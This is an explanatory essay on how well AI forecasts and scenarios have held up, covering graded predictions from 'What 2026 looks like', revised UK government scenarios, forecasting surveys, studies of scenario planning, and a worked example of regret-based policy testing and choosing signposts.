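A forecaster who already expects to move a date earlier should do so now. Good revisions therefore look unpredictable, and a change of direction is not in itself a fault. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved later three times in a row and then earlier three times in a row. Such runs can be a sign that each revision was too small, though six revisions are too few to be sure. The size of the swings is a larger problem for anyone using the dates. A ministry that planned around Lifland's January 2026 median of 2035 would have had to redo its plans before the end of the year.

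None of the dates in the table has passed, so they can't be scored yet. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, it will never be possible to score them, because the latest forecasts assume no such slowdown.

### The record of "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), has a longer track record. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its claims about the years 2022 to 2024.

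| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The evaluation prints totals of 8 and 6 for the last two columns, but its own rows add up to 9 and 7.)

The score is 67% if partly correct claims get half credit. The share of fully correct claims falls from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect in a story where each year builds on the last. The evaluator and Collier both found the results impressive.

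Astral Codex Ten lists three misses, two of which were events that came sooner than predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 rather than 2025. The third was a predicted wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. Scott Alexander was a co-author of AI 2027 when he wrote the list, so it is not an independent judgement.

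Since 2018, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded its own predictions for the following 12 months. By its own count, 33 of the 69 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Kokotajlo's 67% is higher, and he was looking further ahead, but the two sets of claims may differ in difficulty. A prediction that chatbots will become more popular is much safer than one that a named company will release a particular product by December.

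Fame also distorts the comparison, since people went back to *What 2026 looks like* partly because it had turned out well. *2025 in AI predictions* collects many forecasts that almost nobody remembers. One person expected a score of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best system reached 37.2%. Another expected a small, continuously learning model to match GPT-4 within six months, which didn't happen. If a hundred people write detailed stories, one of them will probably look prophetic by chance. Kokotajlo was right about too many things for luck to be a satisfying explanation, but a reader in 2021 had no easy way of knowing which author to trust.

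### Britain's 2023 scenarios

The British scenarios from 2023 describe 2030, so their accuracy can't be fully judged yet. But Annex C of the 2026 report from the Government Office for Science shows how the office changed each scenario after three years of events, and gives the drivers scores from 1 to 5.

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access up from 1 to 2; adoption down from 2 to 1 |
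| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability down from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety down from 4 to 1; cooperation down from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth, a new and more favourable scenario, takes its place |

The office presents these numbers as updates, not as a scorecard, and they are not strictly comparable because it also moved the ends of the capability scale. Even so, AI agents had gone well beyond the bottom of the original scale by mid-2026, so that end of the scale has proved wrong. The office now says AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint".

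Nothing has yet ruled out the scenarios with rapid progress. Openly available models have stayed close to the best closed ones, about three months behind by one estimate in the report, which fits the 2023 scenarios' interest in who would control AI. International cooperation has become more fragmented, so the office lowered its score for Take-Off. Events so far have stayed within the range the scenarios covered, but that range was so wide that almost any team would probably have achieved this.

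### Other forecasters over the same years

In late 2024, the AI 2025 forecasting survey asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median answer was about right on two benchmarks, one of AI research tasks and one of hard mathematics, and fairly close on two others. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores.

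Two of the survey's questions overlap with AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The real figure was 81%, and AI 2027 was also too optimistic about this test. On revenue, the respondents' forecast for the leading companies was about half the true total, while AI 2027's forecast for one company was only slightly too low. Ajeya Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that her own survey forecasts were also somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. This is the opposite of the usual complaint that people in AI exaggerate how useful the technology is. Cotra answered the survey in December 2024, almost four months before AI 2027 appeared, so the scenario's writers had more information than she did.

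Two older forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Their Brier scores on that question, where lower is better, are about 0.95 and 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

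The superforecasters were further off than the experts, though one question is not enough to rank the two groups. AI 2027's early overestimate looks small compared with either group's error, but AI 2027 was written more than two years later, when much more evidence was available.

None of this shows that scenarios beat surveys. The survey's organisers chose their questions beforehand, whereas a scenario's grader picks out claims that seem gradable, and those tend to be about benchmarks and money. Almost nobody has graded the scenarios' claims about politics or AI systems' goals. Very few AI scenarios are also old enough to grade. Polyscene's backtests add some cases, but its makers chose them with hindsight.

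The essay *Situational Awareness*, which forecast AGI by 2027, is another of the few forecasts that have been graded. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to change the grading criteria later.

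Checking a forecast's inputs can be more informative than checking its predicted date. In 2020, Cotra published a model that estimated when AI would become transformative from the computing power it might need. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of that model. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing they would get for it, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. According to the review, the true rate was 200%. Over five years, a 30% rate gives a 3.7-fold improvement and a 200% rate gives a 243-fold one. Anyone who checked only the predicted date would have had to wait decades to notice this error.

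### Do scenarios improve decisions?

An inaccurate scenario can still be useful if it makes people prepare for something they would have ignored. Psychologists and management researchers have tested parts of this idea, although not with scenarios about AI.

When people are asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains some unknown quantity, they usually give one that is far too narrow. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker reported in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1993, business students who had worked with scenarios gave wider ranges. A wider range is an improvement for someone who was overconfident, but width alone doesn't show that the range is centered closer to the true value.

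Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) studied framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, a minister might approve a safeguard described as stopping 90% of attacks but reject the same safeguard described as letting 10% through. Management students who went through a scenario exercise were less affected by the wording, and the researchers found that they also made better decisions.

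Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked professionals who plan freight transport in the United States to judge long-term investments before and after using scenarios. The planners' confidence did not rise or fall overall, but they liked an investment more if it was useful in the scenario they had just considered and less if it was useless there. After seeing several scenarios, they also tended to prefer flexible options.

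The result with professionals is the most relevant to government. If experts shift towards whatever works in the scenario they are given, whoever chooses the scenarios has a good deal of influence over the investments. A department that reads only about rapid AI progress will probably want to spend more on it, whether or not rapid progress is likely. Tetlock's finding that specialists came to believe too many of the futures they imagined points to the same danger.

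None of these experiments followed a decision for years to see how it turned out. Doing so would be expensive. Suppose half of all planning teams make a good choice without scenarios and 60% make one with them. A researcher would need nearly 400 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would then have to wait for the results. This difficulty helps explain why the case for scenarios still rests heavily on stories about Shell. The experiments support the smaller claim that scenarios can change how people judge a plan, sometimes for the better.

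### Stress-testing a policy

A team stress-tests a policy by assuming each scenario in turn is true and asking where the policy would fail. The Government Office for Science suggests asking what would help or hinder the policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and which actions are worth taking in more than one scenario.

Britain's health department extended each of the three scenarios it had kept further into the future. It examined all three under the same headings (the health system, social care, patients' experience, the workforce and fairness), which made the results comparable. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector about whether the scenarios were believable and what was missing.

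The published case study explains the procedure well but names no policy that the department changed because of it. The office also says that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios, which shows there is demand for them but not that they helped. Because the department kept only futures with highly capable AI, an action that works in all three could still fail if progress slowed. For example, a hospital system that cut training places for radiographers would have too few of them in Slow Burn, a scenario the exercise left out.

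The inspectorate's team can test three options against three futures. The figures are invented net benefits in millions of pounds.

| Option | Research automated, light limits | Research automated, strict limits | Research not automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hire the full staff in 2027 | 300 | 60 | −100 |
| Hire a small core and expand if the signpost appears | 220 | 80 | −20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

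The team can compare regrets without assigning any probabilities. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. The largest regret is 100 for the full staff (if research is not automated), 80 for the small core and 300 for doing nothing. A team that wants to keep its largest regret low would choose the small core.

Probabilities can change that answer. Suppose limits stay light in four-fifths of the futures where research is automated. If the chance of automation is 34%, as the team first estimated, the small core is worth £32 million more on average than the full staff. If the chance is 62%, the team's later estimate, the full staff is worth £7 million more. That lead is too small to rely on when every figure in the table is a guess. The team could reasonably stay with the small core, but it should have a plan for hiring quickly.

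### Choosing signposts

The small core is only a good option if the team notices in time that it needs more people. The British guidance includes questions about how policymakers would know which future they were moving towards and what they would have to measure. A signpost is useful only if it would look different in different futures, which isn't true of many popular measures of AI.

Suppose an AI company's revenue would pass some figure in 80% of the futures where research is automated by 2030 and in 70% of the others. Seeing revenue pass that figure would raise the team's estimate of the chance of automation by 2030 from 62% to only 65%. A sign that would appear in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second would raise it to 87%. That sign is worth much more effort to track, even though revenue is easier to follow.

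People disagree about how many such signs exist. Second Thoughts said that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect something messier make much the same predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that there would be plenty of evidence before then, though it would need careful interpretation, and the author softened the claim. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves guessed in February that by the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would happen in 2027.

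The number of hospitals using AI would be a weak signpost for the health department, because adoption is high in all three of its scenarios. The department could instead track the share of AI decisions that a clinician checks before anyone acts on them, because people stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, while AI systems carry out whole projects with little supervision in Transformation Economy. It would also have to decide in advance what to do if the share fell below, say, half, and which official would have to do it. Otherwise, it would probably report the number each quarter without acting on it.

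### A checklist for someone else's scenario

1. Did the authors mean it as a prediction, a test for plans or a future to aim for?
2. What does it assume about governments and companies slowing AI down, and, if it is a warning, about people acting on it?
3. How likely do the authors think the main outcome is, apart from the details of the story?
4. Which claims have a date and a measure, and how many of those were already true on publication day?
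5. Would a simple trend line have made the same correct predictions?
6. Who did the grading, which claims did they leave out, and how did they average the rest?
7. What else has the same author predicted, including the forecasts nobody quotes?
8. Which single assumption would move the result most if it were wrong?
9. What would the authors have to see, and by when, to give the scenario up?
10. Would you do anything differently if you believed it?
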